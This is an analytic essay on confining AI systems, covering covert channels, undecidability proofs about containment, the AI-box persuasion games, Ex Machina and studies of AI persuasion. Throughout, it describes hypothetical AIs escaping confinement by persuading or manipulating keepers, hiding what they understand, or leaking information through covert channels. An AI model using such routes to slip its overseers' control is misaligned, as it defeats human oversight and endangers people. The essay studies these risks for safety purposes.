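Like any box, these measures make the machine less useful. Keepers who want a century's worth of research have to let it think for that long. Vinge raised a similar objection to the other half of Drexler's plan, which was to build rules into the machine's mind. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than unrestricted ones, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions. A machine that is switched off for most of the day has the same disadvantage.

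Drexler understood the pressure of competition, and wrote that with swift replicators or advanced AI, "a lag of a single day could be fatal". He argued that the democracies should keep a lead large enough to proceed with caution. This implies that only a developer who is well ahead has time to confine a machine and examine it. Vinge had less faith in caution, and expected progress towards superhuman machines to continue even if every government in the world was terrified of them.

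### How much a fast mind can learn from little data

Thinking longer does not give the prisoner any new observations. If a lock has a million equally likely combinations, the prisoner needs about 20 bits of information to identify the right one, or the answers to 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. That information has to come from outside the prisoner's mind. The prisoner could try the combinations one by one, but the keepers can count and limit those attempts, as a cash machine does with wrong PINs.

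Yudkowsky argued in "That Alien Message", a parable from 2008, that people should take little comfort from this. He puts human beings in the prisoner's position, in a world where the average person is about as clever as the cleverest few per cent are now. The stars begin to change brightness in a sequence that turns out to be a message from beings outside the computer simulation in which humanity lives. These beings think far more slowly than people do, so people have years to study each small piece of data. They work out the physics of the outer universe from very little data, conceal how much they understand, and eventually gain power outside. By then three days have passed for the senders and half a billion years for humanity, a ratio of about 60 billion to one. Yudkowsky also claims that an ideal reasoner watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity,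 Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

Yudkowsky's parable makes a stronger claim than Vinge's example because the people in it start out knowing nothing about the world outside. Vinge puts "you" in the house, already knowing how doors work and how people behave. An AI trained on a large share of human writing is closer to Vinge's prisoner. Rationing its new observations would still leave it with much of the knowledge it needed to deal with its keepers.

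Some objections concern what the data contain. The blogger titotal argued on the forum LessWrong in 2023 that even a superintelligence would not arrive at general relativity from a few frames of a falling apple. Over a fall of one metre, Einstein's and Newton's predictions differ by roughly a billionth of a metre, far too little for a webcam to show. Yudkowsky had said only that relativity would be among the reasoner's hypotheses, perhaps behind Newton's theory, so the objection does not refute his exact words. But a confined mind that has many possible theories and no way to choose between them can't rely on any of them to plan an escape.

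*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* raises a related objection to the idea that a superintelligence could design a new kind of self-copying molecular machine, one not based on living things, that works the first time. The post argues that the designer would need completely new experiments on how the parts interact with one another and with their surroundings, which would require high-quality laboratories and prototypes. A confined machine would therefore wait a long time for each result, and its keepers would decide whether the experiment happened at all.

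*If Anyone Builds It* suggests a partial answer by describing organisms as marvels of nanometre-scale engineering. These examples can inform guesses about what a smarter designer could achieve, but the book treats the time needed to invent such technology as a separate question. A designer that started from known proteins would probably need fewer experiments than one that started from nothing, though it is much less clear that it would need no experiments at all.

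Both sides can accept that no reasoner can learn more from its data than the data contain, and that people usually learn less than they could. They disagree about how much people miss, which must depend on the subject. In pure mathematics, a mind with a century to think might go far beyond human knowledge without any observations, but it could never deduce a random password if nothing it had seen depended on that password.

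### Two stories about keepers

Theodore Sturgeon's "Microcosmic God" (1941) follows the keeper of fast minds instead of the prisoners. Kidder, a biochemist impatient with the pace of human science, breeds the Neoterics, tiny intelligent creatures whose generations pass very quickly. He keeps them in a sealed enclosure on his private island, sets them problems by making their surroundings harsher, and punishes disobedience with mass death. They provide him with a stream of inventions. When a banker who has grown rich on these inventions turns against him, Kidder asks the Neoterics for an impenetrable shield, and they build it. The story ends with the narrator worrying about the day when the creatures, after countless more generations, decide to take it down.

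Kidder wants fast creatures because he wants fast results, and he never seriously doubts that they will obey him. He has enormous power over them, but only while they cannot resist him, and his requests make them steadily more capable. The shield is very close to Vinge's "helpful advice" because it does what Kidder asked and also puts the Neoterics beyond the reach of everyone outside. This is only a resemblance, and Vinge does not cite the story in his essay.

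In Greg Egan's "Crystal Nights" (2008), the billionaire Daniel Cliff uses an extremely fast computer to evolve intelligent creatures, the Phites, in a simulated world. He hopes they will make discoveries faster than human researchers can. Because their world is software on his machine, he can stop it or rewrite it, which gives him more control than Kidder has over living animals in Theodore Sturgeon's "Microcosmic God". But the Phites cannot learn about real matter from a simulation, so Cliff gives them a way to experiment on it. They use what they learn to create their own universe and leave him behind.

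The ending goes far beyond known physics and is not evidence about real machines. But in Egan's story, thinking faster cannot make up for a lack of observations, and Cliff removes that limit himself by giving the Phites access to experiments. He could have kept them confined by denying them the experiments or stopping their clock, but then he would not have got the discoveries he built them for.

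Both keepers lose control because they want something from their captives. If the Neoterics were slower, Kidder would wait longer for his shield, but it would be just as hard to penetrate. Likewise, in Vinge's house, a prisoner who thinks no faster than its masters but is a much better engineer could free itself through a design they cannot check. If the masters never act on anything it writes, even a prisoner who thinks a million times faster has to find a flaw in the building that it can exploit alone.

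Keepers of a machine that thinks faster than they do cannot count on noticing trouble and reacting in time, so they need safeguards in place before they switch it on. Vinge's larger conclusion, that confinement is impractical, also requires the keepers to follow advice whose consequences they do not understand, a premise that appears in his symposium wording. Competition could plausibly lead them to do this, but Vinge discusses competition in connection with rules built into a machine's mind and does not apply it to the keepers.

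## Can a box be shown not to leak?

By 1973, computer scientists had stopped thinking of a box as a wall with one guarded door, even though the programs they wanted to confine were far simpler than any AI. Most stories about a confined machine use this picture. Ava in *Ex Machina*, for example, lives behind locked doors and needs somebody to open them. If real boxes were like this, the keepers could inspect the wall once and then watch the door.

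### Lampson's confinement problem

When many customers shared one computer, a customer might want to run somebody else's program, such as one for working out taxes, and have to give it private data. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) explained that designers already knew how to stop the program from reading or changing any other data, but that it could still pass the customer's data on to its owner. Unlike wrong results, which at least give the customer some evidence of a problem, a leak usually goes unnoticed. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

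Lampson used the term "covert channel" for a path that carries information though nobody intended it to. A burglar who sees letters piling up at a door, for example, may infer that the family is away. Inside a computer, any effect that one program can vary and another can observe might work in the same way. Lampson noted that even if the effect is tiny, as long as it is not zero, sender and receiver can use the methods of information theory to get a message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly. At one bit an hour, a program could send 8,760 bits in a year, enough for about a thousand characters of ordinary text.

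Anyone confining a program therefore has to account for every observable effect it has. Lampson thought that the number of channels was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and that the designers of a trustworthy system should list them all and block each one. But he doubted there was a rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Finding one open channel is enough to show that a system leaks, but designers need a complete list to show that it doesn't, and they may never know whether theirs is complete.

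Lampson's "total isolation" rule, under which a confined program may not call any other program, is sufficient without a list of possible leaks. He rejected it as impractical because routine requests to the operating system would break it. His more workable rules let the program call others if those are also confined or if the customer trusts them. For the remaining channels, the customer specifies in advance what may go through, and the operating system makes the program conform. If enforcement takes too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

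Lampson's program has an owner outside who knows what signal to look for, but a boxed AI may have no such partner, and a hidden signal that nobody can read would do it little good. But Lampson's customer could safely read the program's results, while an AI's keepers can't assume its answers are safe to read. Nor can they specify those answers in advance, because if they knew them they would not need to ask. Researchers writing about the engineering of AI confinement between 2012 and 2017 took up Lampson's problem and discussed how much usefulness people would have to give up for security.

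### Chalmers's leakproof world

In a 2009 talk, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed creating an AI inside a simulated world and confining it there. According to a blog report, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), he called this the safest route to superintelligence. The developers would give the AI no input from outside, allow no "red pills" and go slowly. The term comes from the film *The Matrix* (1999), in which a red pill lets people leave a simulated world. Chalmers referred to the film several times, but the report does not show that it gave him the idea for the proposal.

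In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), David Chalmers concluded that a simulated world that leaks no information is impossible, or at least pointless. He argued that an AI is of no use or interest to people unless it affects them. They must at least observe it, and whatever they learn is information that has left the simulation and affects their own world. They could prevent this by never looking, but then they would have no reason to build the simulation.

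Chalmers also argued that the keepers would have to stop information from getting in. People control the exit, so an AI that understood human psychology could get them to open it through its behavior, even if it never spoke to them. Some information gets in anyway, because people design the simulated world and an AI could infer things about them from the design. In a footnote, he compared this to looking for evidence of a designer in our own universe, and mentioned Robert Sawyer's novel *Calculating God* as a fictional variant. He concluded that a superintelligence would almost certainly escape if it wanted to.

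The point about observation does not fully support that conclusion. When keepers look at a simulated world, they let information out without releasing the AI. Whether the AI could escape depends on how much it can send and how people act on it. Chalmers's case for escape rests mostly on the claim that a superintelligence could work out how to manipulate its observers.

He still recommended simulated worlds for the early stages of AI, because he thought they were almost certainly safer than giving the machines bodies. If the keepers disliked what they saw, they could slow the simulation's clock while they worked on something else. He thought they might have to rule out switching it off, since the systems inside could be conscious.

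Chalmers seems to have arrived at the problem independently of work in computer security. In a later reply to commentators, he found it especially interesting that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy traced the problem to Lampson.

### Counting bits

If some information has to come out, the keepers can at least limit how much. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and each further answer doubles the number of messages the machine can send.

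| Yes-or-no answers | Possible messages | Enough to pick out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | nothing |
| 1 | 2 | one of two options |
| 10 | 1,024 | one item from a list of a thousand |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | one item from a list of a million |
| 33 | about 8.6 billion | any one person alive |

Keepers learn nothing from a machine that gives no answers. With 20 yes-or-no answers, chemists could find the most promising compound in a list of a million, if they already had the list. They could not get the design of a new machine this way, because a design takes far more than 20 bits to write down. A page of 2,000 characters, using only letters and spaces, can carry up to about 9,500 bits.

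The count is correct only if the answers are the machine's only observable effect. If the machine may also decline to answer, each reply has three possible values instead of two, and 20 replies can select among about 3.5 billion messages, more than 3,000 times as many as before. Anything else that people outside can notice increases the total in the same way.

Limiting the number of bits a machine can send also limits how many different messages it can choose from, but not how much harm a message can do. If engineers ask whether a reactor is safe to start and the machine falsely answers yes, that one bit could cause a disaster. The limit prevents the machine from sending its keepers a new blueprint, but it doesn't make the machine's advice about their existing blueprints trustworthy.

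### The proof that no procedure can detect all harm

The original plan for an AI box was to release the AI once its keepers believed it was safe. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that no procedure can make this kind of judgement correctly in every case. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a revised version in 2021.

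The argument uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program and every input. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code, then runs for ever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stops if the prediction is that it will run for ever. The prediction would be wrong in both cases, so the procedure cannot exist.

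The proof that nobody can detect all harm has the following steps:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, called Harm, that takes any program and its input and always answers correctly, in a finite time, whether running the program will harm people.
2. Choose any program T and any input I. Build a new program that runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. Running T on I harms nobody, because that computation is isolated from the outside world. The new program therefore causes harm if T stops, and only if T stops.
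4. Apply Harm to the new program. If the answer is "harmful", T stops. If the answer is "harmless", T runs for ever.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Since no procedure can do that, Harm does not exist.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that nobody can currently judge. It checks each even number from four upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but they have not proved the conjecture. The program is a few lines long and easy to read, but certifying that it never opens the safe would require proving the conjecture.

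Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from all programs to a superintelligence by assuming that such a machine must be able to run any program on any input, and that its programming language includes at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that the "containment problem" is incomputable, meaning that no single procedure solves every case of it.

### What the proof leaves open

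Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a machine when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise allowing it to act. The proof depends on the second half of this definition, because a keeper who refuses every program blocks all the harmful ones without having to solve the halting problem. The theorem therefore does not rule out a box that stays shut. Yampolskiy had recommended in 2012 that people never release an AI from its box. Chalmers wasn't sure he agreed, because he thought somebody would probably build an unconfined AI eventually and that it would be better if the first one was benign.

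The proof itself relies on a kind of box, since the computation in step 3 is harmless because it is isolated. An abstract machine is isolated by definition, but a real computer has side effects of the sort that concerned Lampson. A proof about a program's code won't cover them unless the mathematical description of the computer includes them. The theorem and the confinement problem are therefore separate difficulties. Even if a procedure could predict everything a program was written to do, its users would still have to worry about what the hardware does while running it.

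The main published criticism is *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. It accepts the mathematics, which it traces to Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem, but points out that the result concerns arbitrary programs, while people who want to know whether an AI is safe are interested in a particular program. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, and researchers have formally verified that an operating system does what its specification requires.

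Yampolskiy accepts this point for simple programs, although he is among the most pessimistic writers on the subject. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he says people can verify a fixed noughts-and-crosses program from its source code and control it fully. He argues that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, and that nobody has proved that it can be.

CSER also rejects the assumption about superintelligence, since developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Even if a machine can run them, its safety is not necessarily undecidable. For example, a machine that runs any program it receives, discards the result and does nothing else is harmless. The problem of undecidability arises if the result of an arbitrary program can determine whether the machine does something harmful.

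It is less clear whether a very capable AI could be both useful and limited in this way. Alfonseca and colleagues think it could not, because formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling, and a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change has to take in the state of the world. CSER answers that the problems people care about are not arbitrary, so a system that solves them need not be arbitrary either. Neither side proves its claim, and CSER concedes that complex programs may be very hard to predict in practice, even if no theorem shows that predicting them is impossible.

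Alfonseca and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Their 2021 text, unlike the 2016 version, already acknowledged that people might settle for approximate solutions. They wrote that the error rate would then be, at best, "arbitrarily small, yet positive". This overlooks a checker that is allowed to give no verdict. Such a checker could avoid ever passing a harmful program, but it would also turn away harmless ones. In January 2021, before the criticism appeared, Alfonseca told Yuan (2021), a reporter for the technology site Synced, that if nobody ever builds artificial general intelligence, "our theorem will become just a theoretical exercise".

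They also discuss why undecidability causes so little trouble today, when people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety. They mention a 1965 Arthur C. Clarke story in which the world's computers take command of society as soon as the telephone system connects them, and remark that people use smartphones every day and nothing has happened. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, leaves out these qualifications, though the text correctly says that no single algorithm can settle every case.

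### Programs that people can check

Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem does not strictly apply to them. In principle, a checker could follow a program until it stops or returns to an earlier state, which means it will loop forever. But a memory of M bits has 2ᴹ possible states. Just 300 bits, less than a line of text, have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) adds that checking one computer would take a much bigger one, which would itself need checking.

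Melo and colleagues propose building systems from parts already proven to have the desired property, combined only in ways that preserve it. A typical neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input and so always stops. If the input is L bits long, a checker could in theory try all 2ᴸ inputs, though this would take far too long for any sizeable network. Testing each output as it appears, and replacing any unacceptable one with a harmless default, takes less computation. This requires a reliable test of what is acceptable, which Melo and colleagues regard as the main difficulty.

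When developers turn a network into an agent by running it in a loop, where each output leads to another step, the program may no longer be guaranteed to stop. A fixed limit on the number of steps restores the guarantee. A procedure could in principle determine whether a system that always stops is safe, but Melo and colleagues stress that such a system is not necessarily safe.

Pérez-Acle extends the impossibility result toward Lampson's problem. The paper's question comes from Asimov's laws of robotics, which are meant to cover every situation, but the proofs do not depend on the laws. The paper considers several rules, including that a program must never perform a forbidden action and that its published output must not depend on a secret.

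If a program ever takes a forbidden action, anyone who watches for long enough will see it. But no checker can certify every program that never does, because the next step might always be the forbidden one. Secrecy is harder to check. A checker has to run the program once with each possible value of the secret and compare the outputs. Outputs that match so far may differ later, and a run that has printed less than another may have stopped for good or may just be slow. So no checker can confirm all the programs that leak, or all those that don't. This holds even though Pérez-Acle counts only the official output and ignores its timing. The covert channels Lampson described would add to the problem.

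A time limit makes these questions answerable, since the checker can run the program for the whole period in a sealed environment. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. A program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict reached before the time runs out is wrong.

Such programs are rare among ordinary ones. In a test of 2.2 million randomly generated programs, about 1.6 per cent took the forbidden action. Watching the first eight steps missed up to 30 per cent of the violations among the longest programs, but watching 128 steps missed none. This supports CSER's remark that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. The result is less reassuring for boxing a hostile AI, which could make that effort if it writes programs for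 its keepers to run.

The keepers can still protect themselves by accepting only programs that they can prove safe. Part of the Linux operating system already treats small extension programs this way. This approach also rejects some programs that would have done no harm. Pérez-Acle measured how often this happens on very small machines whose behaviour can be worked out completely, using the crudest possible rules, such as accepting only machines that have no forbidden action anywhere. The safety rule accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. For the secrecy rule, the share fell from 35.3 to 10.9 per cent.

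## Could a machine persuade its keeper to let it out?

A proof about a program does not cover its human gatekeeper, who can open even a perfectly sealed box by choosing to. Yudkowsky based his case against boxes on this. In his imagined dialogue, the skeptic says that the amount of security around the AI makes no difference because "Humans are not secure." The other speaker replies that he can always say no, and that he cannot imagine any words that would change his mind. The AI-box experiments began as a bet between two people who held these positions.

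### The bet

In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) announced the results of two games to a mailing list on 6 July. In March, he played the AI in a private chat channel and Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper. Yudkowsky would have paid Russell $10 for holding out, but Russell let him out. David McFadzean said that this proved nothing and that he still could not imagine what even a superhuman AI might say to persuade him. He played in July for $20 and also released the AI. Yudkowsky told the list that this game lasted about four hours, since two hours is only the minimum time the gatekeeper has to listen.

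A member of the list asked what such a game could prove. Yudkowsky replied that people kept proposing to hold an AI until it convinced them it was friendly, and kept saying that nothing could convince them against their will. He wanted to show that the second claim was wrong. This is a narrower aim than showing that boxes fail. If someone predicts that no words could persuade him to release the AI, a single release proves him wrong.

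The players in these two games had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the full rules afterwards, though he says he had already followed the ones that apply to the AI. The person playing the AI may lie and may promise anything within the fiction, but may not offer or threaten anything real beyond the agreed stake. The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so it does not count if he types the words by mistake or accepts a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. The games therefore test only persuasion and exclude the "helpful advice" that Vinge's prisoner uses to escape.

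The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI. He may not consult friends or make the AI address a committee, and he has to stay in the conversation until the minimum time is up. If he asks for a week to think, the AI's player can declare that the week has passed. If he tests a cure from the AI, the AI's player decides how the test turns out. The gatekeeper may resist however he likes, including with bad arguments, flat refusal or dropping out of character, and he settles any dispute about the rules. Neither player may reveal anything but the outcome unless both agree.

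### Later games

In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), Yudkowsky described three more games. By then people were offering him thousands of dollars, including one gatekeeper who would pay $5,000 if he gave in. Yudkowsky thought these people were curious and did not really believe they were immune, but the money tempted him, and he checked that they could afford to lose it. He won the first game and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked who he became when he started to lose.

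He had won both games with small stakes and one of three with large ones. Five games are too few to show that gatekeepers are more likely to hold out when the stakes are large. If the stakes made no difference and the three releases fell at random among the five games, both small-stakes games would still end in a release three times in ten.

Other people, mostly readers of the forum LessWrong, took up the game. The most active player, Tuxedage, reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, with defeats both earlier and later in 2013. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss to an anonymous gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting, and *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection* reports another win for the gatekeeper. Datawitch was surprised to lose in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper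 — and lost*, having first dismissed a housemate's challenge as a waste of time because the outcome seemed certain. The housemate, Ra, playing the AI, got out after about four hours of typing from another room.

| Player as the AI | Gatekeeper | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell, March 2002 | released |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean, July 2002 | released |
| Yudkowsky | three games for larger stakes | one release, two refusals |
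| Tuxedage | one game, reported January 2013 | kept in |
| Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | kept in |
| Tuxedage | SoundLogic | released |
| Tuxedage | two games, reported September 2013 | kept in both times |
| a LessWrong user | anonymous | kept in |
| a LessWrong user | a volunteer | kept in |
| Ra | Datawitch | released |

These are five releases in 13 games. There are also second-hand reports of other releases. A thread on a role-playing forum, *The AI Box Experiment*, mentions another player who got out in 2002. A reader of Tuxedage's post recalled a series of games in which all but one gatekeeper gave in, but warned that his memory was "extremely fallible".

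These accounts don't show how often the AI wins. A gatekeeper who wins after two uneventful hours has little to write about. One person who commented on Datawitch's post had won as a gatekeeper without reporting it, and wondered how many others had done the same. The people who play the AI are also unusual. Many people volunteer to be the gatekeeper, but few want to be the AI, and those who do presumably think they have a chance of winning. Tuxedage, after winning as the AI, still thought that gatekeepers should win by default and called the exceptions a statistical anomaly.

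### What a release is evidence of

Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Critics have objected to nearly every feature of the games, but he or other players had a reason for each.

People complain most about the secrecy. When someone asked for the transcripts in July 2002, Yudkowsky answered that readers would say that particular argument would not have convinced them, and that they would find it harder to reason themselves into feeling safe if they did not know what had happened. His point is fair, since a player facing a different gatekeeper would have said different things. But secrecy also prevents anyone from finding out whether the gatekeeper gave in for a reason that would apply to a real machine. One reader of Datawitch's post pointed out that a gatekeeper might have taken a bribe, or might have wanted to spread the word about the dangers of AI. He suggested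 that a trusted third party read the conversation and answer only a few yes-or-no questions about it. Something close to this happened once, when a LessWrong user read the record of the game between Tuxedage and SoundLogic and confirmed that it followed the rules. Such a check is better than nothing, but it can't reveal motives the gatekeeper kept out of the conversation.

Datawitch defended secrecy on other grounds. She had said a lot during the game that she would not want on a public forum, and she thought the conversation would have gone differently if she had not expected it to stay private. Another commenter added that a gatekeeper who knows the record will be published has a strong reason to refuse, whatever he thinks of the argument, because he does not want to be known as the one who let the AI out.

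Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on cryptography, wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been and what they had imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He proposed that other people question the gatekeeper in public beforehand and give him reasons to keep the AI in. That would show how firm he was without revealing anything about the game. Yudkowsky liked the idea and promised to suggest it next time.

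Yudkowsky accepted only gatekeepers who recommended boxing as a strategy and said they could not imagine giving in. This makes sense for a test of their claim, but it also restricts the sample to people who enjoy arguing about superintelligence. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* compares the gatekeeper with a prison guard, and suggests that if Yudkowsky were in jail, he would be very unlikely to talk a guard into freeing him within a few hours. The people who played gatekeeper were probably easier to persuade than a prison guard would be, because they think a lot about strange scenarios and are unusually willing to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

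The essay argues from Tolkien's novel, treating the Ring as a hostile AI that offers each person whatever would tempt them most. The learned characters fear that they could not resist it for long, but the gardener Sam refuses it because he doubts its promises and wants only one small garden. By the standard of Yudkowsky's own essay on fictional evidence, this proves nothing about guards, since Tolkien decided who would resist. The comparison with prisons is better evidence. Readers replied that an ordinary prisoner has little to offer, that the guard would almost certainly be punished, and that the prisoner would have to spend years in hiding. But someone who released a dangerous AI might well expect punishment too, and the rules of the game let the AI's player declare that there will be none.

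The rule that the gatekeeper must keep listening is easy to defend. Keepers who never listen to a machine get nothing from it, as Chalmers argued about simulated worlds, and anyone who claims to be immune to persuasion should be able to sit through two hours of it. The related rules about delay and advice are harder to justify. A commenter on one of the games said that he would answer many of a real AI's arguments by promising to think about them overnight and discuss them with other clever people. The rules do not allow this, though it is easy to do and keepers would still get most of what they want from the machine. Requiring several days' notice before a release might have changed the outcome of SoundLogic's game. When asked later whether releasing Tuxedage still seemed right, SoundLogic said no "after a fair bit of thought", and described the decision as a phase that had lasted quite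 a while.

Finally, a human plays the AI. Supporters say this handicap strengthens the result, because if an ordinary person can get out in an evening, a superintelligence with years to try surely could. Datawitch made this argument and added that a real keeper would have to resist in eight-hour shifts. The argument works only if a machine in a real box could also use whatever persuaded the gatekeeper. A player who knows that a housemate is typing in the next room, and that nobody will be harmed, has much less reason to hold out than the keeper of a dangerous AI.

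Colin Hales, a member of the mailing list, objected that an AI would need contact with people to understand its jailer well enough to argue its way out, and that an AI with such contact would never have been in the box. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but said that some people would propose training an AI with outside exposure and boxing it afterwards. Developers of language models now do roughly this when they train a model on large amounts of human writing and then test it in isolation, so the objection is much weaker than it was.

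The games show that some people who felt certain they would refuse were mistaken, but they are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. Datawitch was already sure before the game that a real superintelligence could escape, and wrote that winning would have been little evidence that she could hold out against one. If a win would not have reassured her, her loss can't be much reason for more alarm.

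### *Ex Machina* as a confinement design

In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), the confined machine is a robot named Ava. Nathan, who founded a search-engine company, invites a young programmer named Caleb to his remote house for a week to examine her. Caleb talks to Ava through a glass wall while Nathan watches on camera. Caleb believes he is testing whether she is conscious, but he has not been told the true purpose of his visit. Nathan tells him the real challenge is to show Caleb that Ava is a robot and see whether he still feels she has a mind.

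Nathan is in fact testing whether Ava can use Caleb to escape. He used Caleb's internet searches to select him as a decent, solitary man, and all but admits that he designed Ava's face to suit Caleb's taste in pornography. Caleb is therefore part of the test, and his reports on Ava's mind matter less to Nathan than what he does after she asks for help.

The house has several engineering faults. Ava can cause power cuts through the equipment that charges her batteries, and the cameras go off during them, so she can talk to Caleb alone. Lampson would have wanted the designer to list this effect before switching her on. Nathan notices the problem and hides a battery-powered camera in the room, which lets him hear the pair agree on a plan for the following night. But Caleb had guessed that Nathan might be listening and had changed the door controls the night before, so Nathan learns of the plan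 too late to act on it.

The more basic fault is that Nathan runs the test on working locks. To find out whether Ava could win Caleb over, he needed only to see Caleb decide to free her. He could have given Caleb controls that were not connected to anything, just as the gatekeeper in an AI-box game types words that open no real door. Because the locks are real, the result Nathan is looking for is also the escape he should be trying to prevent, and he has nobody to call when it happens. Ava and another robot kill Nathan. Ava then locks Caleb in the house and leaves on the helicopter that has come to collect him.

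The film came out twelve years after the first AI-box games, so it can't have inspired them. It is harder to say whether the games influenced the film. In interviews, Garland has traced it to a long argument with a friend in neuroscience who did not believe machines could be conscious, and to *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010), a book by Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. Shanahan, who advised on the film, has also described the book as an influence. In one scene, Caleb types a short program that would print the book's ISBN if someone ran it. This is excellent evidence that the film borrowed from the book, but the book is about consciousness and does not connect the film to Yudkowsky's games, even though Caleb resembles a gatekeeper.

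Caleb is in a worse position than Russell or McFadzean, who knew the other side would try to get out and had resolved to refuse. He comes to judge Ava's mind, and nobody warns him that his own sympathy is being tested. Ava's face and voice may help her, but the gatekeepers who gave in had only text, so a body can't be necessary.

It is less clear how much it helps that Nathan tailored Ava to Caleb. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews conflicting results on personalisation. Researchers found in 2024 that messages an AI had tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, but a larger set of experiments in 2025 found only small effects.

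In both the film and the standard game, one person can open the door alone, which is dangerous even if that keeper is very reliable. Suppose he has one chance in a thousand of giving in on any given day. Over 1,000 days, he has about a 63 per cent chance of giving in at least once. If two keepers have to agree on the same day, and each gives in independently of the other, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. In practice they would not be independent, because an argument that works on one might work on the other, and the one who gave in could help to persuade his colleague. Yudkowsky listed a committee of gatekeepers among the variants that others might try.

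### Whether Caleb acts wrongly

Caleb discovers recordings of earlier robots that begged Nathan to let them go, and one that battered its arms to pieces against a door. He also learns that Nathan intends to wipe Ava's memory. If she can suffer, he has good reason to think that she is being wronged and that nobody else will stop it. The AI-box games largely lack this problem, because the gatekeeper knows that the prisoner is a person who will log off when the game ends. Some players have still worried about it in principle. A reader of Tuxedage's post wrote that it would be immoral to lock up an uploaded human mind or anything reasonably equivalent.

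A conscientious keeper who comes to believe that the machine can suffer has an honest reason to let it out, and may therefore be less reliable than one who does not care. People form such beliefs easily. *There's no I in AI* (2024) describes how a secretary testing Joseph Weizenbaum's chat program ELIZA in the 1960s asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly advocated for the company's chatbot LaMDA, which he believed to be sentient.

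Still, whether Ava can suffer and whether it is safe to free her are different questions. Doctors sometimes have to isolate a blameless patient with a dangerous infection, and they owe that patient decent treatment and release once the danger has passed. Similarly, Ava's possible suffering gives Caleb reason to object to how Nathan treats her and to resist the wiping of her memory, but it is not evidence of what she will do once outside. His alternatives are poor, since Nathan controls the house and will have erased her before Caleb can tell anyone. Caleb may have been right to help her and still reckless to assume that a being he pitied would be kind to him. The film leaves Ava's motive unclear, and he knows no more about it than the audience does.

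### Measured persuasion by AI systems

In 2002 a person had to stand in for the AI because no machine could hold such a conversation. Researchers can now measure how well real systems persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The researchers tested models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

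In three of the experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the position again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which positions to argue, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

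| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion against the control group | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their results improved so little that the change could have been chance. In the first two experiments, no human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent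 of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

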